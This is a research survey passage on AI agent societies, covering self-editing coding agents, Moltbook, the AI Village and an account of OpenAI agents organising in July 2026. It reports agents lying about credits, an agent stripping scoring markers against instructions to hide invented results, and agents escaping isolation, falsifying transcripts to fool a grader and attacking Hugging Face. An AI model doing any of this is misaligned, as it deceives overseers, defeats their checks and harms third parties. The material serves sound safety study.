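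There is less evidence that agents obey the rules they pass. In Rehm's game they have no choice. Agents in Emergence World could break the rules, but Akkil and colleagues counted new articles without measuring whether anyone followed them. The Claude town had no crime, but its agents might have behaved just as peacefully without a constitution. Akkil and colleagues also confirmed 18 deceptive messages in that town, more than in any other. In these messages, agents begged for credits and claimed to have none, though the records showed that they did. The same lie sent to five neighbours counted as five messages, so the 18 came from only a few episodes.

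The best evidence that agents obey rules is still Project Sid's tax experiment, in which villagers paid less tax after voting to lower the rate. An experiment cited by Asaria and colleagues suggests that written rules alone may not restrain agents when breaking them is profitable. In simulated markets, severe collusion between agents fell from 50% of runs to 5.6% when the system enforced rules against it, but a written ban in the prompt made no reliable difference.

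To test whether agents in Emergence World obey new articles, researchers could copy a town at the moment a proposal passes, add the article to one copy and leave it out of the other, then repeat this for many proposals. If agents behaved the same way in both copies, the articles would have little effect.

No agents in these experiments are reported to have changed the procedure for changing rules, for example by lowering the share of votes an amendment needs or by taking the vote away from some members. The agents in Emergence World could have tried, because the 70% requirement was part of an article open to amendment. A lower threshold would have had an effect only if the software that decided which proposals passed also applied it. Rehm fixed the voting procedure and left constitutional amendment to later work. The July collective's vetoes are closer to a change of this kind, because no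 one had given those agents a procedure for making decisions.

Asaria and colleagues expect that societies like theirs could eventually revise their own institutions, but they have not yet asked theirs to do so. Agents could rewrite the calls, the invitations and the judges' instructions, because all of these are text. The researchers consider the supply of computing power the natural point of human control, because agents can't enlarge it by rewriting a document. That holds only if the agents can't obtain resources in some other way. The society's institutions kept the labs' identities separate, but all the labs used the same computers. In one of the society's projects, an agent looked through the jobs running on these computers, mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier work and cited the results.

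## Experiments with agents that rewrite themselves

Agents in Emergence World could vote for a new tool but could not edit the software they ran on. Other experiments let agents edit their own software and pass it on to later agents. The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. This theoretical program would change any part of itself once it had proved that the change was beneficial. In practice, nobody can prove this for most changes, since even a tool that looks useful may make the model that uses it perform worse.

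### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their agents could edit the software around a language model, such as its prompts, tools and order of work, but not the model's weights. The first agent could only run commands and view or overwrite whole files. The system then repeated this cycle 80 times:

1. It picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
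2. A separate model read the record of a task that the parent had failed and proposed one improvement.
3. The parent made this change to its own code, which produced a child.
4. The child attempted a set of coding tasks and received a score.
5. If the child could still edit code, it joined the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

To choose parents, the system gave each agent a weight based on α, the share of tasks it solved, and *n*, the number of working children it already had:

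w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent's chance of selection was its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent with a score of 50% and nine children had a weight of 0.05, and an agent with a score of 20% and no children had almost the same weight, 0.047. The system therefore explored weaker agents too. This helped, because the best agent's ancestors included two that had scored lower than their parents.

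The best score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These 2025 scores depend on that year's models, so the differences between versions of the system matter more than the scores themselves.

One agent built a tool that replaced a chosen passage of a file instead of the whole file. Others began to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best. Nobody specified these changes, though the prompt in step 2 asked for a general improvement and suggested new or better tools. Programmers know both ideas well, so the models could have learned them in training.

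The changes did not always help other models much. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5%, compared with 19% for the starting agent. But the best Polyglot agent, which had evolved with o3-mini, beat the starting agent by only about one point when both used Claude models.

### What self-editing and the archive contributed

The researchers also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed. The Polyglot scores here are for a subset of 50 tasks:

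| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39% | 28% |
| The highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |

When the starting agent made every edit, it produced 80 children, as many as the full system, and could build on any of them. It achieved nearly two thirds of the full system's gain on SWE-bench. The full system scored 11 points higher, which suggests that its edited agents had become better at editing. However, the full system cost about $22,000 and this version about $10,000, so some of the difference may come from extra computation. Chance is a less likely explanation on Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

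Without the archive, a bad edit made every later improvement harder. Only about a third of the agents produced this way could still edit code, compared with half in the full system.

This is better evidence of cumulative improvement than TerraLingua's chains of texts, because each agent had to solve problems that people chose and could check. But people also designed the inheritance system.

### A perfect score without the work

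In another experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In long conversations, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and a made-up result as ordinary text. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed, although it had not run any.

The researchers' software put markers in the record whenever an agent used a tool, and the scoring program used these markers to detect invented results. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 through genuine improvements. Another scored 2 after only two rounds of edits, but it had removed the markers, against its instructions, so the scoring program could no longer detect invented results.

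The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents while the agents edited themselves, because this kind of cheating happened more often when agents could see the code. They also looked for cheating in the main experiment, where the model that proposed improvements could see the hidden tests for failed tasks, and found no agents that had simply stored the answers.

### Letting agents edit the improvement procedure

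*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes several related systems, including Gödel Agent, which modifies its own code while running, and Live-SWE-Agent, which improves its tools while it works on a software problem. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers wrote the procedure that turned a failure into a proposed change, and agents could not alter that procedure. Agents could still get better at improving themselves, because editing their own code is a coding task. Getting better at other kinds of work, such as writing poems, does not make an agent better at editing its code.

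Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, therefore made the improvement procedure part of the program that agents could edit. They told the first agent little more than that it could modify any part of the code. They tried this on two tasks at once. In one, agents predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, they wrote the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. These are median scores from five runs on test tasks:

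| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| The same, adapted to these tasks by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improvement procedure | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |

Hyperagents did about as well as the version that people had adapted by hand, and the differences were not statistically significant. The starting agent's zeros on paper decisions exaggerate the improvement, because it scored zero for giving answers in the wrong format. An agent that accepted nearly every paper was right about half the time.

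Without being told to, the agents also recorded scores across generations and kept notes on what had worked, so that they could learn from earlier attempts. In one run, generation 66 accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy was 52%, down from 61% two generations earlier. In its notes, the agent attributed this to an overcorrection in generation 65, and it responded by writing stricter criteria for rejection.

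To see whether such methods work elsewhere, the researchers moved evolved agents to the new task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They split each agent into the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements. With 50 attempts, the evolved improvement part raised a starting agent's score from 0 to 0.62, while the original improvement part produced no gain in a typical run. Some of the evolved part's gain again came from formatting the answers correctly. When the researchers started from a grader that already worked, evolution raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

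The evolved agents' advantage was also mostly a head start. After 200 attempts in which the improvement procedure could keep changing, they reached 0.64 and agents that began from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not significant. These results show that agents can learn reusable ways to improve other agents, but not that the improvement keeps accelerating.

### Groups that share what they learn

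In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a child inherits only its parent's code, so useful tools in other branches may never reach it. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades et al., 2026) addressed this by evolving agents in pairs. Both parents contribute their past code changes and the record of a task they failed. Each then reads the combined material and edits its own code, which produces two children.

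The system chooses parents by multiplying each agent's success rate by the square root of its novelty. An agent's novelty measures how much the set of tasks it solves differs from those of the four most similar agents. An agent that solves 40% of tasks and has a novelty of 0.25 scores 0.20, so it ranks above an agent that solves 60% and has a novelty of 0.09, which scores 0.18.

Weng and colleagues compared this group method with their own version of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Both methods produced the same number of agents at about the same cost. The group method scored 71.0% on SWE-bench and 88.3% on Polyglot, compared with 56.7% and 68.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Partway through, the researchers switched both methods to a stronger Claude model. Evolution therefore does not account for the whole rise from the starting scores of 20.0% on SWE-bench and 38.2% on Polyglot, but the switch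 does not explain the gap between the methods, because it applied to both.

Sharing seems to have helped by bringing useful tools together in one agent. The researchers identified nine important tool functions on SWE-bench, of which the best agent from the group method had eight and the best agent from the other method had five. Under that other method, agents in separate branches had found the remaining four, but the best agent never received them.

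In another test, the researchers put a bug in an agent's code. Agents in a group fixed it in 1.4 rounds on average, compared with five for agents on their own. This is less surprising, because the other member of the group had a version without the bug.

### One improving agent or an improving collective?

The agents in these groups improved together, but each still solved its tasks alone. A single agent achieved the 71%, and it would keep its abilities if the researchers deleted all the others. Sharing made the search for a good agent more efficient, but it did not produce a team that could do more than its best member.

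A collective could also improve by changing how its members work together, without changing the members themselves. Fei and colleagues, who compared the seven historical institutions, cite some steps in this direction. GPTSwarm adjusts both the agents' prompts and the connections between them, and EvoMAC changes agents and connections while the system is in use. Fei and colleagues point out that researchers usually test such methods with only one underlying model, so the resulting arrangements may not suit other models.

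Researchers could use two tests to separate individual improvement from collective improvement. They could replace every member of an evolved group with a fresh copy of the starting agent, but keep the group's roles, rules and shared notes. If the new group did better than a group of fresh copies without them, some of the improvement would be collective. They could also test an evolved agent outside its group to measure how much it had improved as an individual. Both tests could show improvement, since a group can improve its members and its organisation at the same time.

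### What the designers still decide

The designers of all three systems chose the model, the tasks and the scoring method. In the main experiments, they also chose the rule for selecting parents.

In a separate experiment, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let agents rewrite the selection rule, which initially chose at random. In every run, agents replaced it within a few iterations with versions of the upper confidence bound, a standard formula that adds a bonus for rarely tried options. The median test score across the two tasks was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 when agents could change the rule, and 0.532 with the researchers' own rule. None of these differences was statistically significant. The agents changed how their population evolved, but the method they used was probably in their models' training data.

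No agent had permission to change its score. The agent that removed the markers changed its score indirectly, by altering what the scoring program could detect. If agents could freely rewrite their scores, they could raise them without getting better at anything.

Keeping the tasks and score fixed can also limit improvement. Hyperagents stopped improving within a few hundred iterations, and the researchers suggest that the agents may have run out of things to learn from the same tasks, as AdA did in its simulated world. The researchers propose changing the tasks and scoring along with the agents. In terms of the Price equation, agents now write many of the changes that happen during copying, while people still largely decide which changes count as successful.

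### Can an isolated society of agents stay safe?

A score that people set gives agents information from outside their population. In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider agents without such information. They claim that a society of agents cannot evolve continuously, stay completely isolated and keep its safety properties at the same time.

They represent human standards of safety as π*, a probability distribution over all possible texts that puts nearly all its weight on safe ones. Pₜ is the distribution of the texts that the society learns from in round *t*. The gap between the two is

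D(π* ‖ Pₜ) = Σ π*(z) log(π*(z)/Pₜ(z)),

where the sum runs over every possible text *z*. The gap is zero if the distributions match. It is large if the society hardly ever produces texts that should be common. The argument then has four steps:

1. **Isolation:** the society's next state, Θₜ₊₁, depends only on its current state, Θₜ. A theorem called the data processing inequality then gives I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ). The society cannot gain information about human standards.
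2. **Sampling:** in each round, the agents train on *N* texts that they wrote themselves. A kind of text with probability *p* is missing from this sample with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. If it makes up one text in 1,000 and the sample contains 1,000 texts, the chance is 37%.
3. **Forgetting:** if a kind of safe text is missing, along with everything similar to it, the agents become less likely to write it in future.
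4. **Drift:** the rarer this text becomes, the more often it is missing. Other texts take its place, and the gap grows whether those texts are unsafe or just a narrower range of safe ones.

The third step is the weakest, because Wang and colleagues assume it instead of proving it. The first step shows only that information about safety cannot increase, so that information could stay the same. The assumption about forgetting covers only rounds in which the text is missing. In other rounds, chance may make the text more common.

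Sampling also removes rare unsafe texts, just as it removes rare safe ones. Suppose 1% of a society's texts are unsafe and each generation exactly copies the proportions in its sample. The expected share of unsafe texts then stays at 1%. If this continues until only one kind is left, there is a 1% chance that it is the unsafe kind. For unsafe texts to take over more often than this, something else has to favour them, such as a reward for agreeing with other agents.

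The measure can also be misleading, because the gap grows if a society stops writing many kinds of harmless text and keeps repeating a few others, even if nothing it writes is dangerous. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect isolated societies to become less varied, but does not prove that they become unsafe.

Wang and colleagues suggest several remedies, including outside checks on the training texts, fresh data from outside and regular returns to an earlier safe version. The last remedy weakens their claim of impossibility, because a society could store a copy of its original model and return to it automatically, without new information from people. Each return would undo some of the society's evolution, so one could object that it no longer evolves continuously. But the society could instead keep evolving and use the stored copy to review new training texts, although the old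 model might not recognise new kinds of harm.

Wang and colleagues also tested two small systems based on the Qwen3-8B model for 20 rounds each. In one, an agent wrote questions and another learned to answer them. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory. Both systems became easier to trick into answering harmful requests and less accurate on questions about common misconceptions. In the question-writing system, the average harmfulness of answers under attack rose from an already high 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5.

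These results show that safety can decline in such systems, but not that isolation caused the decline. Neither system closely followed the process in the argument, in which agents learn to reproduce a sample of their own texts. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that further training can also weaken a model's safety when people supply the data. The paper's other examples come from Moltbook, a social network for agents, which people outside the network could influence.

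Researchers could test the claim by running several copies of the same society, all with the same amount of training, and giving outside safety corrections to only some of them. A third set could use a stored copy of the original model as a reviewer. If safety declined only in the copies with neither corrections nor a reviewer, isolation would matter, but a society could compensate for it from within. If safety also declined in the copies with the stored reviewer, Wang and colleagues would have a much stronger case that people need to stay involved.

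## Open platforms: what agents do when left to talk to one another

In the experiments described so far, the researchers knew what they had told their agents. On an open platform, thousands of people bring their own agents, and nobody has a complete record of the agents' instructions. The best-studied example is Moltbook, which opened on 28 January 2026.

### How Moltbook worked

Moltbook is a site like Reddit where agents post, comment and vote in forums called submolts while people watch. The most common software for running these agents was OpenClaw, which wakes an agent on a schedule, called its heartbeat, and loads text files that describe its character and memories. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners use these files to set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, although some probably specify far less than others. Moltbook added its own file, telling agents to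 wait at least four hours between visits and suggesting topics, such as something they had helped their human with that day.

According to Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), more than 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook within three days. Some announced a religion called Crustafarianism, others posted manifestos against humanity, and some appeared to be inventing a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Then researchers at the security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open to anyone. About 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents that the site claimed to have. The news site 404 Media found that people could post as any agent.

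Activity peaked in the second week and then declined (*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, 2026). On 10 March Meta announced that it was buying Moltbook. Moltbook's team would join Meta's Superintelligence Labs (Bloomberg, *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents*, 2026). A Meta spokesperson praised the founders' "always-on directory" for connecting agents (Ars Technica, *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network*, 2026). Agents kept posting after the sale, and Lai, Woemmel and colleagues collected about 13.5 million posts and comments that 181,585 agents had written by 15 June (*Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, 2026).

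### Did the agents change one another?

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) examines whether taking part in Moltbook changed how agents behaved. The data ran to 8 February and included 290,251 posts and about 1.8 million comments. The researchers converted each post into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so they could measure how similar two posts were.

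After the first few days, the average of the vectors for the site's posts barely changed from one day to the next. Individual posts remained very different from one another, and new phrases kept replacing old ones. The stable average is weak evidence of a shared culture, because thousands of agents that never read one another's posts could also produce a stable average.

To test whether votes affected what an agent wrote, the researchers divided its posts into consecutive blocks of, for example, ten. In each block they picked out the 30% of posts with the best scores and the 30% with the worst, then calculated

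NP = Δ(bottom) − Δ(top).

Here Δ(top) is how much further the agent's writing is from its popular posts in the next block than in the current one, and Δ(bottom) is the same for its unpopular posts. If its writing moves 0.05 closer to its popular posts and 0.02 further from its unpopular ones, NP is 0.02 − (−0.05) = 0.07. An agent that learns from votes should have a positive score. The scores centred on zero and looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random.

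Commenting on a post made no measurable difference to an agent's later posts either. Its next 20 posts were, on average, no more similar to that post than its previous 20.

The researchers also looked for lasting leaders, using a score that rises when influential agents comment on an agent's posts. Only a few agents scored highly on any one day, and the top agents changed from day to day. To look for a shared memory, the researchers published 45 posts that asked agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Fifteen received comments, but the comments named a user or post on only five, and only one received valid recommendations. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents interacted without influencing one another, and that a large population and frequent interaction are not enough to produce socialization.

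These tests could have missed some influence. With blocks of this size, an agent needed 20 posts for the test of votes and 40 for the test of comments, but agents that posted averaged only about seven posts each. The results therefore describe the most prolific agents, whose writing also changed least over time. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that 10% of posts received about 97% of all upvotes, so many agents had few votes to learn from. Two thirds of the 45 posts about influential users received no comments, compared with 19% of all posts, so these posts are weak evidence of what agents remembered.

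Other studies differ on how much agents adapted. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026), which covers Moltbook's first 100 days, concludes that submolts differ in language because agents joined communities that already suited them. But *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites a finding that agents shift what they write towards patterns that attract upvotes.

Lai and colleagues followed agents for several weeks and found that their posts became more repetitive. They measured the distance between posts on a scale where identical texts are 0 apart and unrelated Reddit posts are about 0.89 apart. In a typical week, posts by the same agent were 0.49 apart, compared with 0.79 for posts by the same Reddit user. The distance between an agent's posts shrank by about 0.013 a week during its first four weeks, and agents also became slightly more similar to one another. Interaction may not be the cause, because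 an agent that keeps rereading its own notes might become repetitive without any influence from others.

### A word that did spread

Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, traced how one agent's vocabulary spread to others in the same dataset that Li and colleagues used. The agent, AI-Noon, assisted a Muslim household in Singapore and was configured with Sufi traditions and prayer reminders. On 29 January it described the *isnad*, the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars check to decide whether a report about the Prophet Muhammad is authentic. Within hours, eudaemon_0, an agent building a security tool for its owner, took up AI-Noon's vocabulary. Agents began to use "isnad" for the record of who had written and checked a piece of software. One agent credited eudaemon_0 with the idea and asked how agents could verify the isnad of their own memory files.

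Agents other than these two used the word in 4,618 posts and comments. Over two thirds of these named neither agent, and the rest named eudaemon_0 about 42 times as often as AI-Noon. The word appeared in only about 0.2% of the dataset, so its spread could easily have been too small to show in Li and colleagues' averages. Lewis counted posts and comments, not agents, so a few agents may have written many of them.

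eudaemon_0 once published two comments of more than 700 characters each within a thousandth of a second, so nobody was typing them at that moment. But its owner had given it a job in security, which probably made it more receptive to a method of checking sources.

### How much did people steer?

Ning Li tried to estimate how many agents were acting on their own. An agent that posts only on its heartbeat should do so at fairly regular intervals, and a person who tells it to post at other times disrupts them. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

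CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / mean interval

An agent that posts every four hours has a CoV of 0. An agent that posts four times at one-hour intervals, then once more 13 hours later, also has a mean interval of four hours, but its CoV is 1.3.

| CoV | Li's interpretation | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 29.9% |
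| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

These shares cover the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, about 18% of the agents in the data.

Irregular timing is weak evidence of human influence. Lewis notes that an agent may post off schedule because another agent mentioned it, or go silent because its owner shut down a laptop, which could explain the 13-hour gap. Lewis also describes an agent called Ronin, whose 522 posts and comments came at very uneven intervals. On eleven occasions it published three or more within two seconds, far faster than a person could type. This makes one of Li's examples doubtful. Li credits human influence for the site's first post about consciousness, which discussed error correction in several fields. The author was probably Dominus, an agent with a post on that subject. That same night, Dominus published a 601-character comment less than half a second after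 its previous one.

Owners can still steer agents that run on a regular schedule. Lai and colleagues surveyed 53 owners of relatively distinctive agents. Fifty had changed their agent's setup, and about two thirds made changes at least weekly. One owner said in an interview that they had limited an agent to the topic of food affordability, then added finance when its replies became repetitive. An agent can keep the same schedule after such a change. Because owners kept supplying new material, Moltbook was not the kind of isolated society that Wang and colleagues expect to become unsafe.

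Li's main check on the method used a shutdown of Moltbook, which went offline on 31 January after the security breach. Owners then had to reconnect their agents. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This may only mean that attentive owners reconnected their agents first, whether or not those owners told the agents what to write. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Li states that the regular agents came back first.

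The dates are also inconsistent. Li dates the restart to 3 February and says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but a 44-hour shutdown would have ended on 2 February. Li and colleagues recorded about 164,000 interactions on 2 February. If Ning Li's analysis used 3 February as the restart date, its "first six hours" began a day after many agents had returned.

### The Church of Molt

Crustafarianism is a good example of how steering changes what a post means. On 29 January an agent announced that "The Church of Molt is open" and that 63 seats for prophets remained. The author's timing was irregular, and Li considers the absurd humour and specific numbers typical of a person. But a language model could have written the post too, so its origin remains uncertain:

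- The owner may have written the post. In that case it is a person's joke and not evidence of what agents do.
- The owner may have told the agent to start a religion and left the details to it. The religion was then in the instructions, and the agent supplied only the doctrine and style.
- The agent may have thought of the religion after reading other posts on a scheduled visit. Only then would the founding be something that nobody had asked for.

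The post would look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, researchers would need the owner's messages and the agent's logs.

Even if a person wrote the founding post, other agents that joined without being told to would have done something their owners had not specified. Li found that the share of content about Crustafarianism fell from 0.51% before the shutdown to 0.18% afterwards, and infers that Crustafarianism depended on human effort. But the novelty may have worn off, and promotional posts were also taking up a larger share of the site.

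### Why a busy platform may not be a society

Neither the number of agents nor the number of comments on Moltbook is a good measure of its social life. A screenshot in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows the homepage listing over 2.8 million agents but only about 1.5 million posts, so at least a million of those agents had never posted. Ning Li attributes about 32% of the comments in an early sample to four accounts that one person probably controlled, and nearly all of those comments were written on 5 February. In Li and colleagues' larger dataset, two of the same accounts wrote almost a fifth of all comments.

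*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* reports that Moltbook's agents had a median of 2.5 interactions a day, compared with one for Reddit users. But tens of thousands of agents were active for less than two weeks, and only hundreds for three months or more. Agents rarely returned one another's comments. Ning Li found that about 1% of the links between agents were mutual, compared with 20–30% in human social networks. Li's dataset included only 11.6% of all comments, so the true figure is probably higher. But Yunbei Zhang and colleagues, cited by Lewis, found only 4.1% in a different dataset.

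A script can post thousands of comments, so a high comment count does not show that newcomers are learning the site's customs. Researchers could test for learning by creating many agents with the same model and files and assigning them at random to submolts, the site's topic forums. If the agents came to write like their neighbours, a tendency to choose submolts that already suited them could not explain the similarity.

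### The AI Village

The AI Village, another public project, has far fewer agents but follows them for much longer. AI Digest, a group that tracks what AI can do, started it in April 2025 with four agents. Each has its own computer and can talk to the others in a group chat. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, writes that the agents share a goal and can also communicate by email and through Google Docs. The organisers set the goals. After a year the Village had 15 agents, according to Shaastra's *How AI agents societies evolve*. AI Village's review of 2025 reports that in the first few months the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and organised an event in a park for 23 people, with help from people in the chat.

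According to AI Digest's *How the AI Village works*, an agent writes down what to remember before starting a new session, and it sees these notes in every later session, even after the goal changes. When the notes become too long, it has to shorten them. An agent that leaves the Village can return later with its notes intact.

Anyone can read these notes and see what an agent retained from an exchange. According to Shaastra, agents differ in which parts of their day they record. On Moltbook, researchers usually have only the posts and must guess what an agent remembered.

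The notes can also reveal steering that would otherwise be hard to detect. In an example from *The Best Lack All Conviction*, someone sent Claude Opus 4.5 a couplet by W. B. Yeats and stressed that it was important to remember. The agent saved the couplet in its memory under a heading that began with "CRITICAL". If it had acted on the couplet weeks later, people who had seen only its public messages might have thought it did so spontaneously.

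In May 2026 the organisers asked the agents to improve their memories. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) reports that the agents "independently converged" on nearly identical multi-tier note systems, scripts to guard against mistakes, and a common standard for inventories. It is hard to show that agents who share a chat converged independently, and similar models may choose similar designs even without communicating. The common standard is better evidence of coordination, since it is useful only if several agents follow it. AI Digest warns that AI-written summaries of the Village's goals may contain inaccuracies.

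The Village's membership, models and working hours have changed, and there is no second Village for comparison. The organisers could test whether the agents influenced one another's designs by repeating the memory goal with copies of the same agents and the group chat turned off.

### What was unspecified?

Agents on these platforms probably did some things that their instructions didn't mention. Owners are unlikely to have told so many agents to talk about isnad, and the Village's organisers asked for better memories without prescribing a design. We can't tell whether this is also true of Moltbook's religion and manifestos without seeing the owners' prompts. Posts about "my human" followed the site's suggestions.

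Researchers outside the AI companies cannot tell whether training rewarded any of this. Lewis has a good argument that some of the content was not copied from training data. Developers had finished training the models before Moltbook opened, so accurate remarks about the site in its first days must have come from what the agents read while using it. But the agents wrote these remarks in familiar forms, and their models had already learned about religions, manifestos and internet forums. The isnad is also an old human idea. Its use for checking software may be new, but someone would have to search for earlier examples to establish that.

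None of these studies tested whether a single agent could have produced the same results. To test this, the Village's organisers could give one agent the same goals and the whole group's running time. For Moltbook, researchers could ask one agent to write an entire imaginary forum and check whether a religion or a private language also appears in it.

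## How OpenAI's agents organised themselves in July 2026

Researchers who study Moltbook have the agents' posts but rarely their instructions or reasoning, whereas the investigators of the July collective had all three. The investigators included Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests what AI agents can do, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each of which records what one agent did and what it wrote while reasoning. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their analysis runs to 91 pages and appeared on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account.

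The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. Each task names a program and a vulnerability in it, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. From 7 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and intended each to work alone. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

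About 1,200 of the agents got past the restrictions that should have isolated them, and by the end of 13 July they had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### A shared goal based on a mistake

An agent with an impossible task could pass only by cheating. Within four hours, according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated grader would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended vulnerability. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so an agent could have passed just by submitting the flag.

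Over the next few days, much of what the collective did was meant to get around this imaginary check. Agents looked for ways to fool the grader or tamper with its evidence, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how the grading worked.

OpenAI's agents had better reasons for their belief than the agents in TerraLingua that convinced one another all food was deadly. But OpenAI's agents could not easily correct their belief either, because each agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it never saw its result and could not tell the others.

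The belief also divided the members into two groups. Agents called a member "poisoned" if it had seen the flag for its own task, because they expected the grader to find the flag in its transcript and disqualify it. Some warned newcomers not to look. Poisoned agents seemed to have less to lose, and others later used this to persuade them to take risks for the group.

### Names and replies

Some agents began exchanging messages on an earlier board about five hours before the main one existed, but it attracted far fewer agents. The agent that founded the main board did not know about the earlier one. It called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had decided that the task was impossible and had noticed other agents working in parallel. On the evening of 8 July it posted a few words asking for ideas.

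Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. The founder does not seem to have realised that it had started this, because it reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

The board was a long list of short entries, which the agents' usual tool displayed in reverse alphabetical order. The founder began its message with "zz", which put it at the top of the list, and the other agents did the same. After this prefix, agents typically wrote the message's type, such as ASK, ANSWER or OFFER, then the sender's name and often the recipient's. They usually ended a question with the label to use in a reply. V8REG, for example, asked for answers that began with "zzANSWER_V8REG", which would have been easy to find in the list. Agents often took their names from their tasks, and those with the same task added different letters,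 as 23619B and 23619E did.

The prefix is a convention, since another would have worked as well. Two published messages from the earlier board, both by the same agent, begin with the sender's name and have no "zz". This suggests that the same kind of agents could have chosen a different format, as Anagnou and Salge's third test requires. But the earlier board used a different technical method, so the prefix may have had no advantage there.

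Wijk and colleagues found that many messages seemed to lack the context other agents would need, yet agents often understood them immediately. The researchers suggest that the agents had implicit common ground because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks. If so, the agents needed less explicit agreement than strangers would, and they may have adopted formats quickly partly because they shared habits.

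These are the main practices that the investigators counted. One message could use several of them:

| Practice | First seen | Use by the end of 13 July |
|---|---|---|
| Replies addressed to a named agent | 8–9 July | 24,778 messages |
| Files sent in pieces | 9 July | 5,161 files |
| Mailboxes | 9 July | 19,504 messages |
| Holds, vetoes, plans and assignments | 9 July or earlier | 3,810 messages |
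| Signatures | 13 July | 429 messages |

The figure for replies is probably too low, because the investigators counted only messages in a few strict formats.

### Why some inventions spread

Both agents that invented mailboxes did so because the board's main list had become too long. The first made its mailbox on the evening of 9 July, by which time the list had reached 14 megabytes, but the mailbox went unused. The second agent, 23619E, received a message from 23619B, which had the same task, about five hours after making its mailbox. The first clear case of copying came about eight hours after the second invention, when an agent inspected a mailbox that another had made seven minutes earlier, described it in its reasoning as a new convention, and made its own. The copying agent's mailbox eventually held 124 entries.

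We can't tell from two cases why one attempt succeeded and the other failed. A partner with the same task may have helped 23619E, because the two had a reason to keep writing to each other. Once several mailboxes existed, any agent that read the list could see how they worked.

It is easier to explain the spread of another invention, a way for agents to falsify parts of their own transcripts to deceive the grader. At least three agents seem to have managed this before one called GSTX did. One of the three stopped running about 22 seconds later, probably because its attempt had crashed something, and the other two do not appear to have shared code that was easy to use. GSTX posted reusable code, and several agents soon reproduced its results. The investigators suggest that this difference may explain why the method spread from GSTX, and they note that their reconstructed times could be wrong.

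In general, code probably spread more easily than advice. The investigators ranked messages by how much they changed what readers did, and the highest-ranked message was a bundle of code. The available evidence does not show how many shared tools were better than what an agent would have written for itself.

### A successor that delegated

The agent that took over the founder's work arrived about ten hours after the board began. The founder reasoned that the new agent "can take over research" and posted a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent took a similar name, thanked the founder and became the board's most important early coordinator.

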